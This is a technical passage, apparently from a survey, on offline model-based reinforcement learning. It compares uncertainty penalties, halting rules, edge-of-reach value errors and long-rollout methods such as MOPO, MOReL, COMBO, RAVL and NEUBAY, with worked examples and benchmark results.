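This equation is exact and depends only on errors at states that the *imagined* rollouts visit. The agent can generate as many of these rollouts as it likes, but it can't compute G, which involves the real environment and the true values.

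It can bound G, however. If rewards lie between 0 and r<sub>max</sub>, values lie between 0 and r<sub>max</sub>/(1−γ), so G is never larger in size than r<sub>max</sub>/(1−γ) times the total variation between the modeled and real next states. Now assume that the agent has an estimator u(s, a) that is at least as large as this total variation at every state and action. With λ = γr<sub>max</sub>/(1−γ),

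$$\eta \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r(\hat s_t,a_t) - \lambda\, u(\hat s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]$$

The right-hand side is the return in the model when the reward is r − λu. The agent can compute it without interacting with the real environment and maximize it with any reinforcement learning algorithm.

The same argument limits how much return the agent loses by being cautious. Let ε<sub>u</sub>(π) be the discounted sum of u along the imagined rollouts of a policy π. The penalty lowers π's score by λε<sub>u</sub>(π), and the model may underestimate π's return by up to the same amount. The learned policy has the highest penalized score, so its real return is at least η(π) − 2λε<sub>u</sub>(π) for any π. If π is the policy that collected the data, the model should be accurate along its rollouts, so the learned policy should do nearly as well as π or better.

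With γ = 0.99 and a maximum reward of 1, λ is 99. If u is 0.001 at every step of π's rollouts, the learned policy's return is guaranteed to be no more than 19.8 points below π's, out of a possible 100. If u is 0.01, the allowed gap grows to 198 points. This exceeds the maximum return, so the bound guarantees nothing, and neither does the simulation lemma's bound for the same error. The penalty is then 0.99 per step, which cancels almost any reward.

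In practice, MOPO sets u to the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts, and the user chooses λ. Yu and colleagues say that this estimator lacks theoretical guarantees. They tested it on recordings of HalfCheetah learning to run, with the rewards recalculated so that jumping scored highest. The best recorded attempt scored 1,809 under the new rewards. MOPO averaged 4,017, while the same method without a penalty averaged −981 and varied enormously between runs. On an ordinary running task, the average was almost the same with the penalty (6,406) as without it (6,409). The penalty therefore helped most when the policy had to leave the recorded behavior.

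They also replaced u with the model's true prediction error, taken from the simulator. This raised the running score to 6,984 but slightly lowered the jumping score, to 3,819. A perfect error detector would apparently have helped little on these two tasks, although the true prediction error is not necessarily the ideal penalty.

A penalty can't make up for knowledge the agent lacks. MOPO was tested on a task where the four-legged Ant had to run at an angle to its recorded direction. At 30 degrees, MOPO beat the best recorded attempt. At 60 degrees, it reached less than half of the best recorded score, and at 90 degrees its average return was negative.

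The penalty has since been used for physical robots. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* combines it with PPO, an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy.

### Halting in unknown states

MOReL, which appeared in the same month as MOPO, divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. A pair is known if the agent can guarantee that the total variation distance between the model's and the environment's next-state distributions is at most α. An imagined rollout that reaches an unknown pair moves to an artificial state called HALT, where it stays and receives a reward of −κ at every step. With κ = 1 and γ = 0.99, the discounted return from HALT is −100. The practical version uses four networks and treats a pair as unknown when the largest difference between any two of their predictions exceeds a hand-set threshold.

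Suppose an agent has to choose between two plans, each three steps long, with no discounting. Plan A stays in familiar states, and plan B leads into unfamiliar ones where the model predicts a large reward.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted rewards | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 5 |
| Doubt u at each step | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.1, 0.5, 1.5 |
| Score with no penalty | 3 | 8 |
| Score with λ = 1 | 2.85 | 5.9 |
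| Score with λ = 2.6 | 2.61 | 2.54 |
| Score with λ = 5 | 2.25 | −2.5 |
| Score if doubt above 1 removes the reward | 3 | 3 |

Plan A scores 3 − 0.15λ and plan B scores 8 − 2.1λ, so B wins when λ is below 5/1.95, or about 2.6, and A wins when it is above. A halting threshold of 1 removes B's third reward and leaves the plans tied at 3. MOReL also subtracts a penalty κ for halting, so A wins.

If the model had predicted a third reward of 500 for plan B, a penalty with λ = 5 would no longer stop the agent from choosing it, but the halting rule would still remove the whole reward. Halting is therefore safer when the predicted reward is wrong, but it also gives up more reward. Yu and colleagues point out that a soft penalty lets a policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states. If a hopper has to pass through one unfamiliar posture to reach a fast gait that is well recorded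 in the data, it is penalized only for that step under MOPO, but under MOReL it loses all the reward that would have followed.

Kidambi and colleagues express this cost through T, the first step at which the best policy, running in the real environment, would do something unknown. With an accurate model of the known region and a perfect planner, the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most

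$$\frac{2 r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{T}\big]$$

On a scale where returns run from −100 to 100, the possible loss is about 10 points if the best policy first needs an unknown action after 300 steps, but 181 points if it needs one after 10 steps, which makes the bound almost uninformative.

In experiments, the return in the pessimistic model never rose substantially above the real return, and learning stayed steady long after the version without pessimism had begun to fail. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses nearly the same construction, except that an unknown pair ends the rollout with no further reward instead of a large negative reward. This works as pessimism when ordinary rewards are positive. If each step gives a negative reward, the agent could prefer to end the rollout early.

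### Pessimism about values

A penalty on rewards penalizes errors in the predicted state whether or not they matter. MOBILE, introduced in *Model-Bellman Inconsistency for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), penalizes disagreement about value instead. It computes the target r + γQ(s′, a′) under each network of the ensemble and lowers the value estimate where the targets differ. If two networks predict different positions for the hopper's foot but both positions have a value of 50, there is no penalty. If the positions are almost the same but one leads to a fall, the penalty is large. Sun and colleagues found this measure much closer to the true error in the value target than the measures they compared it with. But it depends on Q, which is learned from the same limited data. *VIPO* also uses feedback from the value estimates to train the dynamics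 model.

COMBO does without an uncertainty estimate. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, compare how often a state and action appear in imagined rollouts, ρ, with how often they appear in the dataset, d. In the simplest case, where the agent stores a separate value for every pair, each update subtracts

$$\beta\,\frac{\rho(s,a) - d(s,a)}{d_f(s,a)}$$

from the usual target. Here d<sub>f</sub> is the pair's frequency in the mix of real and imagined training data, and β sets the strength. In an even mix, a pair that makes up 2% of imagined steps and 1% of recorded ones loses 0.67β. One that makes up 2% of imagined steps and never appears in the data loses 2β. A pair that is twice as common in the data as in the rollouts *gains* 0.67β.

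If the weight β on COMBO's correction is large enough, its estimate of the average value at the start of an attempt is a lower bound on the true average. But the correction depends only on how often each state and action appear together in the dataset and in the model's rollouts. COMBO therefore lowers the value of an unfamiliar action even where the model predicts its outcome perfectly, and so loses some of the benefit of having a model.

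COMBO still did better than MOPO on tasks that required new behavior. It scored 5,309 on the jumping HalfCheetah task. When a robot arm had to learn to close a door from data in which it was rewarded for opening it, COMBO succeeded 98% of the time, against 66% for MOPO and 43% for MOReL. Yu and colleagues suspect that MOPO and MOReL did worse because their uncertainty estimates were poor. On the jumping and angled-running tasks, a linear fit to MOPO's uncertainty estimate did not accurately predict the model's true error.

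Long tasks with rare rewards cause a different problem for penalties. At γ = 0.99, a goal worth 1 point that is 200 steps away has a present value of 0.134, and moving one step closer raises this by only 0.0014. A penalty difference of 0.002 between neighboring states is enough to send the agent the wrong way. *Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Lower Expectile Q-Learning* (Park and Lee, 2024) notes that earlier model-based methods scored near zero on AntMaze, a set of long tasks with rare rewards in which the Ant has to find its way through a maze.

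LEQ learns a *lower expectile* of the imagined returns instead of their mean. It weights the squared error between its value estimate and each imagined rollout's return by 1 − τ when the return is below the estimate and by τ when it is above. With τ = 0.5, the result is the mean. With τ = 0.1, two equally likely returns of 0 and 10 give an estimate of 1, while returns of 4 and 6 give 4.2, although both pairs have a mean of 5. The estimate falls further below the mean when the returns are more spread out, so LEQ needs no separate penalty.

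LEQ also uses ten-step rollouts and averages over targets of several lengths, which makes it less dependent on the value function. It applies the pessimistic rule only to imagined data, since recorded transitions contain no model error. *Conservative Bayesian Model-Based Value Expansion for Offline Policy Optimization* also combines returns of several lengths, to decide when to rely on the model and when to rely on model-free estimates, but Park and Lee say it needs thousands of rollouts to estimate the distribution of returns. To their knowledge, LEQ was the first model-based method to beat model-free ones on AntMaze. A drawback of using an expectile is that LEQ lowers its estimate whenever returns vary, whether because the networks disagree or because the environment itself is unpredictable, as on loose gravel.

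### Training against the worst plausible model

*RAMBO-RL* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) changes the model itself. It searches for the policy with the highest worst-case return across all models that fit the dataset about as well as the best-fitting one. Training alternates between improving the policy in the current model and adjusting the model so that it lowers the policy's value but still predicts the recorded transitions.

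The second step takes an imagined transition and compares r + γV(s′) with Q(s, a). If the outcome was better than expected, the step lowers the probability that the model assigns to it. For ordinary hops, thousands of recorded transitions keep the model's predictions from changing. The dataset has no transitions at a lean of 0.18 radians, so the step can change the model's prediction there from recovery to a fall, and the policy learns to avoid the lean.

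RAMBO therefore needs no uncertainty estimate, but its user still has to choose how far a model may depart from the best fit. A limit that is too tight may exclude the real environment, while one that is too loose makes every unfamiliar action look disastrous. RAMBO also only approximates the search for the worst model, because it alternates small updates to the policy and the model.

### What the proofs need

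RAMBO's theoretical basis is a theorem by Uehara and Sun. It compares the learned policy with any other policy π\*, and the possible shortfall grows with the square root of a *coverage* coefficient, which is at most

$$\max_{s,a}\; \frac{\text{how often } \pi^* \text{ visits } (s,a)}{\text{how often the dataset contains } (s,a)}$$

If the worst case is an action that π\* takes 2% of the time but that makes up only 0.5% of the data, the coefficient is at most 4, and poor coverage at most doubles the bound. If the action never appears in the data, the ratio is infinite, and the theorem helps only if the set of possible models is restricted enough that the other data determine what the action does. The bound also grows with the square of the effective horizon and shrinks as the dataset grows.

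An agent trained on slow hops should therefore perform about as well as the best slow hopping its data cover, but the theorem does not guarantee that it can match a sprint nobody recorded. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) places this theorem and a 2021 analysis by Jin and colleagues in the tradition of planning for the worst environment consistent with the data.

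No algorithm can remove the need for coverage. Kidambi and colleagues prove that in some environments, every offline method falls short of the best policy when that policy uses actions missing from the data. In their experiments, MOReL scored 3,642 on Hopper with data from a partly trained policy and 2,354 with the same amount of data from random actions. On Ant, the scores were 3,663 and 1,001.

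The proofs also rely on assumptions that practical ensembles don't satisfy. MOPO's bound holds only if u is at least as large as the model's error at every state and action, but ensemble disagreement is zero wherever the networks all make the same mistake.

The hopper's simulator is deterministic and the networks predict a bell curve, so the total variation between the two is 1 everywhere, however accurate the model is. An estimator that satisfied the assumption would therefore be 1 at every step, and the penalty of 99 would cancel every reward. MOPO's theory also allows Wasserstein distance, but only if there is a limit on how sharply the true value function changes. Yu and colleagues say such a limit is generally impossible to verify, and the hopper's value can drop abruptly at 0.2 radians, where the attempt ends.

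Uehara and Sun's theorem also requires the real environment to be among the models considered, and it won't be if the networks are too simple to represent foot contact. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that the analyses of both MOPO and MOReL assume the agent knows the reward function. If the agent has to learn it, u must also cover reward errors. The theorems explain why a well-chosen penalty should work, but they can't guarantee how well a particular trained policy will perform.

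### Benchmark results

The early results on Hopper depend heavily on the dataset. In the table, "medium" data come from a half-trained policy, "medium-replay" data from everything that policy did while learning, and "medium-expert" data from a mix of half-trained and expert behavior.

| Hopper dataset | Imitation | MBPO, no penalty | MOPO | MOReL | COMBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.6 | 4.5 | 11.7 | 53.6 | 17.9 |
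| Medium | 29.0 | 4.9 | 28.0 | 95.4 | 97.2 |
| Medium-replay | 11.8 | 49.8 | 67.5 | 93.6 | 89.5 |
| Medium-expert | 111.9 | 56.0 | 23.7 | 108.7 | 111.1 |

On the medium-expert data, MOPO did worse than MBPO, which has no penalty, and no method beat plain imitation. Across all twelve datasets for Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, scores averaged about 37 for MOPO, 64 for MOReL and 67 for COMBO. CQL, a model-free method whose value penalty COMBO adapts, averaged 55.

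Those scores date from 2020 and 2021, and later methods have passed them. MOBILE beat earlier methods on most tasks in two benchmarks, D4RL and NeoRL. LEQ matched the best scores on both and on image-based tasks. But the most recent broad comparison doesn't clearly favor pessimism. Ni and colleagues tested a Bayesian method with no explicit penalty on 33 datasets from D4RL and NeoRL. It matched the leading pessimistic methods overall and set new best scores on seven datasets. On the more realistic tasks, it did best with low-quality data and with medium-quality data of moderate coverage.

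Better scores also don't prove that a penalty works by correcting model errors, since Sims and colleagues found that penalty-based methods fail on most tasks even with a perfect model.

### Choosing the penalty without a test

In the two-plan example, the choice of plan depends on whether λ is above or below 2.6. If every uncertainty estimate were 8.3 times too small, as in Singh's one-step measurements on the ANYmal D robot, the choice would instead reverse at a λ of about 21. A λ that works for one ensemble may therefore not work for another.

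The formula for λ in MOPO's theory isn't enough to choose λ in practice, because it assumes a valid u. Yu and colleagues advise a larger λ if u underestimates the error and a smaller one if it overestimates it. For most D4RL datasets, they tried λ values of 1 and 5 with rollouts of one and five steps, and reported the combination with the best final performance. Measuring that performance required testing policies in the simulator, which a truly offline agent can't do. The COMBO paper notes that such tuning was relatively common in earlier work, so published scores may overstate what these methods would achieve on a robot with only a dataset.

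COMBO's own rule for choosing settings uses no real trials. It compares agents trained with a few different settings and picks the setting with the lowest average value on imagined data relative to recorded data, a sign that the agent isn't overrating unfamiliar actions. But the rule checks only for overrating. Because a larger β directly lowers the same quantity, the rule seems likely to favor strong pessimism, even where a less cautious policy would earn more reward.

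Another approach is to train many policies and estimate from the data which is best. One candidate measure is the *Bellman error*, the gap between Q(s, a) and r + γQ(s′, a′). *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection* (Zitovsky, 2023) recounts that many researchers abandoned this measure after poor results, and identifies conditions under which it can work. Picking the policy with the highest estimate also reintroduces the optimizer's curse.

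Checking u against held-out recordings would reveal a large mismatch in scale without any real trials. But those recordings come from the old behavior, and the penalty matters most where the new policy departs from that behavior.

### Relaxing the penalty when new data arrive

Once the agent can act again, strong pessimism may keep it from collecting the data that would make pessimism unnecessary. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this by training policies offline with different balances between predicted return and uncertainty, then letting each continue learning online. The most pessimistic policy did best when the online task was the same as the recorded one, but the most optimistic did best when the dynamics and rewards had changed. The same reversal appeared in four settings with different tasks and data quality.

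The right balance therefore depends on a task that the agent may not have seen when it chose λ. Trying a new λ for each task would require retraining. Training several policies in advance with different weights helps, but a weighted sum can miss useful compromises. Suppose one policy scores 10 for return and 0 for certainty, a second scores 0 for return and 10 for certainty, and a third scores 4 for both. If the weights sum to 1, the third policy's weighted score is always 4, while at least one of the others scores 5 or more, so the agent never picks the balanced policy.

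The paper's method, HiP3, treats return and certainty as separate goals and builds a pool of policies that balance them differently. Online, the agent uses a simple learning rule to choose a policy from the pool at each step, based on the current state, and continues training that policy. For example, a hopper could use a cautious policy when it is close to falling and a bolder one when its gait is steady. HiP3 had the best average performance on both familiar and changed tasks in D4RL's simulated environments.

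But the selection rule learns from the immediate reward, so it may favor a policy that gains speed now and falls half a second later. It also has to try policies to compare them, and on a real robot some of those trials would end in falls.

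## Can short rollouts and pessimism do harm?

Short rollouts can make an offline agent fail even when its dynamics model is perfect. Every rollout that stops early ends in a value estimate, and for some states training never corrects that estimate. Pessimism also does harm by keeping the agent away from good actions that are missing from its data. It can hide the first problem too, since uncertainty penalties seem to work partly by suppressing the bad value estimates that short rollouts create.

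### Values that never get an update

MOPO, MOBILE and similar methods start their rollouts from recorded states and usually stop them after one to five steps. Each imagined step from state s to state s′ updates the value at s, and the target for that update includes the value at s′. Suppose rollouts last two steps and start from A, a state recorded during an ordinary hop. One rollout goes A → B → D, and another goes A → C → B.

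| Step | Value it updates | Value it uses in the target |
|---|---|---|
| A → B | A | B |
| B → D | B | D |
| A → C | A | C |
| C → B | C | B |

The second rollout ends at B, but the first passes through B on its way to D, so B's value gets updated. Those updates use D's value, which never gets updated itself. Sims and colleagues call D an *edge-of-reach* state, one that some policy can reach at the last step of a rollout but no policy can reach earlier. For the hopper, D might be a backward lean that takes at least two steps to reach from any recorded posture. More rollouts don't help, because each one that reaches D stops there, before the agent can try an action and see the hopper fall.

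Suppose D is really worth 20, but the value network has no data on D and estimates 60. With a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, B's target becomes 60.4 instead of 20.8, and A's becomes 60.8 instead of 21.6. The policy then moves towards D because that path has the highest estimated value. One network computes all these values, so raising A's and B's tends to raise D's too, and the next round of updates starts from a higher estimate. Discounting barely reduces the error, since 95% of it remains after a five-step rollout.

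### The test with a perfect model

Sims and colleagues tested whether model errors are the only problem in offline learning from imagined data by replacing the learned model with the simulator and keeping everything else the same. The usual penalties depend on model uncertainty, which is zero when the model is exact, so MOPO, MOReL and MOBILE all become the same unpenalized algorithm. The table shows MOBILE's D4RL score with its learned model, then with exact dynamics.

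| Robot | Medium | Medium-replay | Medium-expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 74.6 → 72.2 | 71.7 → 72.2 | 108.2 → 84.9 |
| Hopper | 106.6 → 17.2 | 103.9 → 71.5 | 112.6 → 6.1 |
| Walker2d | 87.7 → 7.2 | 89.9 → 7.9 | 115.2 → 7.7 |

Performance on HalfCheetah hardly changed on two of its three datasets, but most of the Hopper and Walker2d policies became almost useless. Varied data should help, because rollouts can reach more states when they have more recorded starting points. The medium-replay data did limit the drop in performance on Hopper, but it made no difference on Walker2d.

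The failure can occur even when the model is imperfect. On Walker2d's medium-expert data, Sims and colleagues blended the learned model's predictions with the simulator's, and MOPO failed as the blend became more accurate, even though they tried penalty weights up to 200. With the purely learned model and no penalty, the estimated values on this dataset passed 10 billion. For exploitation of the model's rewards to explain those values, the agent would have had to find rewards of about 100 million per step, but the imagined rewards averaged 3.96, the same as the real ones.

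A toy experiment isolated the cause. A point moves on a plane by whatever step the agent chooses, and the agent was given these dynamics exactly. Attempts last 30 steps, but training used 10-step rollouts that started in a central square. The policy improved for about 25 rounds of training, then drifted towards places where it had no data. After about 160 rounds it was reaching edge-of-reach states, the values exploded, and the final policy moved to an arbitrary spot on the edge regardless of reward. When Sims and colleagues supplied the correct values at edge-of-reach states only, the policy learned the task, even though the correction affected just 0.4% of the states in training. Correct values are not available in practice, but the experiment is strong evidence that the edge states caused the collapse.

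An online agent has some protection, because it eventually tries a lean it overrates and adds the resulting state to the pool from which its rollouts start. That may be why MBPO, which learns online, could learn several Control Suite tasks when Barkley and Fridovich-Keil gave it an exact model. An agent trained on a fixed dataset lacks this protection, because the data never expand to cover new states.

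### Lowering the values at the edge

Sims and colleagues' remedy, Reach-Aware Value Learning (RAVL), leaves the dynamics model alone and applies pessimism to the value function. It trains N value functions and uses the lowest of them in every target:

$$Q_n(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \min_{i=1,\dots,N} Q_i(s', a')$$

If ten value functions give estimates from 49 to 51 at a familiar state, taking the minimum lowers the target by about one point. If their estimates range from 20 to 60 at D, the target uses 20. This only works if the estimates differ at edge-of-reach states, so RAVL also trains the value functions to differ from one another. In the toy problem, their estimates varied much more at edge-of-reach states than elsewhere.

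With exact dynamics, RAVL scored 101.6 on Hopper's medium data and 103.5 on Walker2d's medium-expert data, where the penalty methods had scored 17.2 and 7.7. With learned models and no penalty on model uncertainty, RAVL averaged 77.3 over twelve D4RL datasets, against 80.0 for MOBILE. EDAC, a model-free method, takes the same kind of minimum but trains only on recorded transitions, so it lowers the value of any action that departs from the recorded behavior. RAVL's imagined data already include the new policy's actions, so it mainly lowers the values of states at the edge. On HalfCheetah's medium data, RAVL scored 78.7 and EDAC 65.9.

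Sims and colleagues also claim that earlier penalties worked largely by accident. Model uncertainty tends to rise with distance from the data, and edge-of-reach states tend to lie far from the data, so a penalty meant for model errors also discourages the agent from visiting those states. The correlation between MOPO's penalty and the disagreement among RAVL's value functions was 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27 on three datasets. These are modest, and a correlation can't show which effect of the penalty mattered. The collapse under exact dynamics is better evidence, because it shows that something other than model error needed suppressing.

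The claim applies best to benchmarks like D4RL, where learned models are accurate over a few steps. Sims and colleagues acknowledge that other tasks may have both problems. On image-based tasks, they kept a penalty on model disagreement alongside RAVL because it improved results.

### Hallucinated values

*Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2020) had described a similar failure in online learning. In its BorderWorld example, an agent moves around a flat area surrounded by a border it can't enter. The action West moves the agent one unit west almost everywhere, so a neural network learns that rule and wrongly predicts that an agent beside the border will move into it. The agent never visits the border, so real experience never updates the values there. If those values start high, the agent learns to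 walk to the border instead of the goal.

The term *hallucinated values* also covers the values of states that the agent can reach but rarely does. An unreachable state enters a rollout only through a model error, whereas an edge-of-reach state can be real and correctly predicted. Both cause damage in the same way: training moves the value of a well-known state towards the value of an imagined one that has had little or no correction.

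Their solution uses a *predecessor model*, which takes a real state and predicts which earlier state and action could have led to it. The agent extends the imagined path further into the past, then updates the value of the earliest state towards the value of the real state at the end. Every target therefore uses a value that real experience has updated. With imperfect models, this was the only one of the four Dyna variants they tested that did not fail in BorderWorld, and they found the same pattern on three classic benchmark tasks.

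However, predecessor models are awkward to train. The states that usually come before a given state depend on the agent's policy, so the correct prediction changes with the policy. Aminmansour and colleagues partly avoided this problem by collecting the model's data under a fixed policy.

### The arm that pessimism never pulls

Pessimism can do harm even without rollouts. In an example by Ni and colleagues, a slot machine has two arms. Arm 0 gives one point half the time, arm 1 gives a reward with an unknown probability, and the dataset contains only pulls of arm 0. An ensemble of reward models trained on this data made closely matching predictions for arm 0, but its predictions for arm 1 were about ten times as spread out. With a large enough penalty on this spread, the agent chooses arm 0 for all 100 pulls, no matter how likely arm 1 is to give a reward.

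The alternative is to train a policy that uses everything that has happened so far in the attempt to do well *on average* over the models that fit the data. Such a policy can try arm 1 and then settle on the better arm. If ten pulls are enough to judge and arm 1 gives a point 90% of the time, this agent expects 90 points and the pessimistic one 50. If arm 1 gives a point only 10% of the time, it expects 46 points, four fewer than the pessimistic agent. In the experiments, the adaptive agent also did slightly worse than the pessimistic one when the unseen arm was worse, and clearly better when it was better.

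The example favors exploration, because a bad pull loses at most half a point on average and the agent always gets another pull. But a hopper that tries an unrecorded lean may fall, which ends the attempt before the hopper can use what it learned.

### Long rollouts in place of a penalty

NEUBAY, Ni and colleagues' algorithm, applies the averaging idea to robots. It trains an ensemble of 100 dynamics models, draws one at random for each rollout, and keeps it until the rollout ends, whereas MBPO may switch models at every step. Each rollout therefore follows one consistent version of the world, and the policy's recurrent network can use the history to infer which one.

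Without a penalty, nothing holds down the overestimated values, so NEUBAY relies on them less. After a rollout of H steps, the value target is

$$\underbrace{\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{j}\,\hat r_{j}}_{\text{imagined rewards}} \;+\; \underbrace{\gamma^{H}\,Q(\hat s_H, a_H)}_{\text{discounted bootstrap}}$$

NEUBAY's value function depends on the whole history, which the formula leaves out. If Q is too high by 100 points at the end of the rollout, a five-step target is too high by 95 points, a 64-step target by 53, a 256-step target by 7.6, and a 512-step target by 0.6. Ni and colleagues extend an analysis by Sims and colleagues to bound this error. Their bound compares the estimate with the policy's true value *in the learned model*, so it leaves out the model's own errors, which longer rollouts make worse.

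Two design choices limit those errors. The first is layer normalization inside each model, which caps how far the state can change in one step, so the state can drift at most in proportion to the number of steps. On HalfCheetah, models without normalization produced exploding states after about ten steps. The cap keeps predictions within a reasonable range, but they can still be wrong.

The other is a stopping rule that sets no maximum rollout length. NEUBAY measures the models' disagreement at every state and action in the dataset and uses the highest value as its threshold. A rollout stops when the models' disagreement exceeds that threshold or when the task would have ended. In 21 of the 23 tasks with a limit of 1,000 steps, a quarter of the rollouts ran for at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task.

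A slightly stricter uncertainty threshold makes rollouts much shorter. A threshold set at the 90th percentile of uncertainty on recorded steps would reject one in ten of those steps. If imagined steps were rejected at the same rate, independently of one another, a rollout would last about ten steps on average, compared with about 100 at the 99th percentile. Uncertain steps probably cluster, so real lengths will differ, but a threshold that accepts nearly all individual steps can still stop most long rollouts.

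### How NEUBAY performed

The table gives average scores on the locomotion tasks in D4RL and NeoRL, a benchmark with narrower datasets. Each row changes one part of the default version, which uses 100 models, no penalty and the highest recorded disagreement as its threshold.

| Version | D4RL | NeoRL |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 80.1 | 64.7 |
| Threshold at the 99.9th percentile | 69.6 | 58.8 |
| Threshold at the 99th percentile | 45.1 | 36.3 |
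| Threshold at the 90th percentile | 22.5 | 16.7 |
| Light penalty (weight 0.2) | 80.4 | 59.8 |
| Heavy penalty (weight 5) | 57.4 | 42.5 |
| 20 models | 71.6 | 60.3 |
| 5 models | 65.9 | 59.8 |
| Policy without history | 75.8 | 66.8 |

Stopping rollouts earlier hurt scores the most. Where scores collapsed, the estimated values were far above the policies' actual returns, as the edge-of-reach account predicts. This nearly replicates the finding by Sims and colleagues, with learned models and a different algorithm. The drop may overstate the effect somewhat, because Ni and colleagues kept the other settings that had worked best with long rollouts. Infoprop works well with a limit at the 99th percentile, but it measures uncertainty differently and also learns online, where real experience can correct the values.

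Removing the history made little difference on these tasks, and the NeoRL average rose slightly. Long rollouts therefore seem to explain most of NEUBAY's locomotion results, while the kind of adaptation that helped in the slot-machine example seems to explain less. Adaptation mattered more in AntMaze, where removing the history cut the average score from 43.2 to 1.3 on the four tasks with non-zero scores.

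Pessimism is still useful in some settings. VIPO, the best pessimistic method in the comparison, averaged 83.6 on D4RL locomotion and 73.3 on NeoRL, ahead of NEUBAY on both. Across AntMaze, LEQ scored 64.9 and NEUBAY 28.8. NEUBAY did worst with narrow data of medium quality, where it was among the best methods on only 3 of 15 datasets. Some tasks clearly needed a penalty. Adding one raised NEUBAY's score on Hopper's medium data from 54.2 to 105.8 and on its random data from 24.5 to 48.2, but each task needed a different penalty weight. In AntMaze, penalties made performance worse.

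Ni and colleagues also chose the history network's learning rate and the proportion of real data for each dataset by testing policies in the true environment. The competing methods used the same kind of tuning, so the comparison is reasonably fair, but an agent with only a dataset couldn't tune this way and might not get these scores.

### Other ways to lengthen a rollout

Later work has mostly accepted that short rollouts have a drawback and looked for models that can predict further. *ADM-v2* (Lin, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) cites the edge-of-reach problem as one reason to imagine whole episodes, which last up to 1,000 steps in D4RL's locomotion tasks. Its multi-step model predicts every state along a sequence of actions and builds on its own predictions only once every m steps. In the paper's return bound, this helps if the largest error within an m-step window stays below a certain multiple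 of the one-step error. For m = 8 and γ = 0.99, that multiple is about 7.7.

ADM-v2 keeps a penalty. It predicts the same moment from several earlier states and lowers the value where the predictions disagree. With full-length rollouts, it set new best results on D4RL and NeoRL, while policies trained in other dynamics models got worse at that length. Ni and colleagues report that in ADM-v2's own tests, long rollouts helped most with a strong penalty and could hurt with a weak one. Long rollouts and pessimism can therefore work together. The rollouts reduce reliance on the value function, and the penalty makes the policy less likely to exploit the model's errors.

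*Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses a model that takes a block of actions and predicts only the state at the end. With blocks of ten actions, a 100-step rollout would need ten predictions instead of 100. The method has no uncertainty penalty, but it is still cautious because the agent chooses only among blocks proposed by a second network, which learns to imitate the recorded ones. The agent picks the proposed block with the highest value. The method did better than other offline model-based methods on long robot tasks, with datasets of up to 100 million steps.

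Chung, Lee and Oh (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models*, go further and train a model to predict the state n steps ahead, for any n, in a single jump. Given the current state and action, the model assumes that the agent follows its policy from there. Their method's average success rate over 100 tasks was 14% higher than the strongest competitor's. But the model learns its prediction for n + 1 steps partly from its own prediction for n steps, so bootstrapping has moved from the value function into the training of the model. Because predictions for large n are poor early in training, Chung and colleagues start with short horizons and cap the longest ones throughout.

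### When to rely on the model, and when on the value function

Ending a rollout moves the agent's trust from the dynamics model to the value function. Whether that helps depends on both. Let b(s) be the size of the value function's error at state s, and let m be the error, in points of return, that one more model step would add. Stopping at ŝ<sub>H</sub> leaves an error of b(ŝ<sub>H</sub>). Taking one more step leaves an error of at most m + γb(ŝ<sub>H+1</sub>). On these figures, stopping is the safer choice when

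$$b(\hat s_H) \;<\; m + \gamma\, b(\hat s_{H+1})$$

Suppose another step adds 2 points of model error and leads to a state where the value function is wrong by 5, so continuing leaves an error of at most about 7 points. The agent should continue if the value function is wrong by 30 at the current state, but stop if it is wrong by only 3. A rule based only on disagreement between dynamics models would treat these two cases alike, because it estimates model error and ignores the value function's error. STEVE comes closer to the full comparison because its weights also reflect disagreement between value functions.

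An agent can trust its model more when the policy corrects deviations. Wissmann, Hein and colleagues (2024), in *Why long model-based rollouts are no reason for bad Q-value estimates*, tested this on a cart that balances a pole. They trained a model on 20,000 steps of random behavior, in which the pole fell after about 22 steps on average. With a fixed list of actions, the imagined path drifted away from the real one, however good the model was. With a policy that reacted to each imagined state, the two paths stayed close for hundreds of steps, even with a mediocre model. If the model wrongly tilts the pole, the policy pushes it back upright, so the error shrinks.

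On a scale where the maximum policy value is about 100, estimates from 1,000-step rollouts with no bootstrapping had a typical error of 3.9, compared with 26.1 for a standard bootstrapped value function. Replacing the bootstrap with rollouts in a simple offline learning algorithm raised the share of training rounds that produced an optimal policy from 3.8% to 23.3%. These results show that long rollouts can be the better choice, but they provide little evidence of how often that is true for a robot like the hopper, because cart-pole has four state variables and no foot contact.

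An agent can trust its value function more when training has updated it at states like the one where the rollout stops, using actions the current policy would take. An online agent with plenty of recent real data often meets this condition. That fits MBPO's results on Hopper, where 200-step rollouts were still fairly accurate but the policy learned better from shorter ones. An offline agent can check whether a state ever appears in its training data as the *start* of a transition, and disagreement among several value functions is a rough sign that it doesn't.

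Sometimes neither the model nor the value estimate is reliable, as when a walking robot's imagined rollout stops at a leaning posture that the data don't contain. The agent can then assign that posture a fixed low value, as MOReL does with its HALT state, or use the lowest of several value estimates, as RAVL does. A fixed value stops the estimate's error from feeding back into training, but if the lean was the start of a faster gait, an offline agent will never find out because it can't collect new data.

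## How should a planner act on its doubts while it is running?

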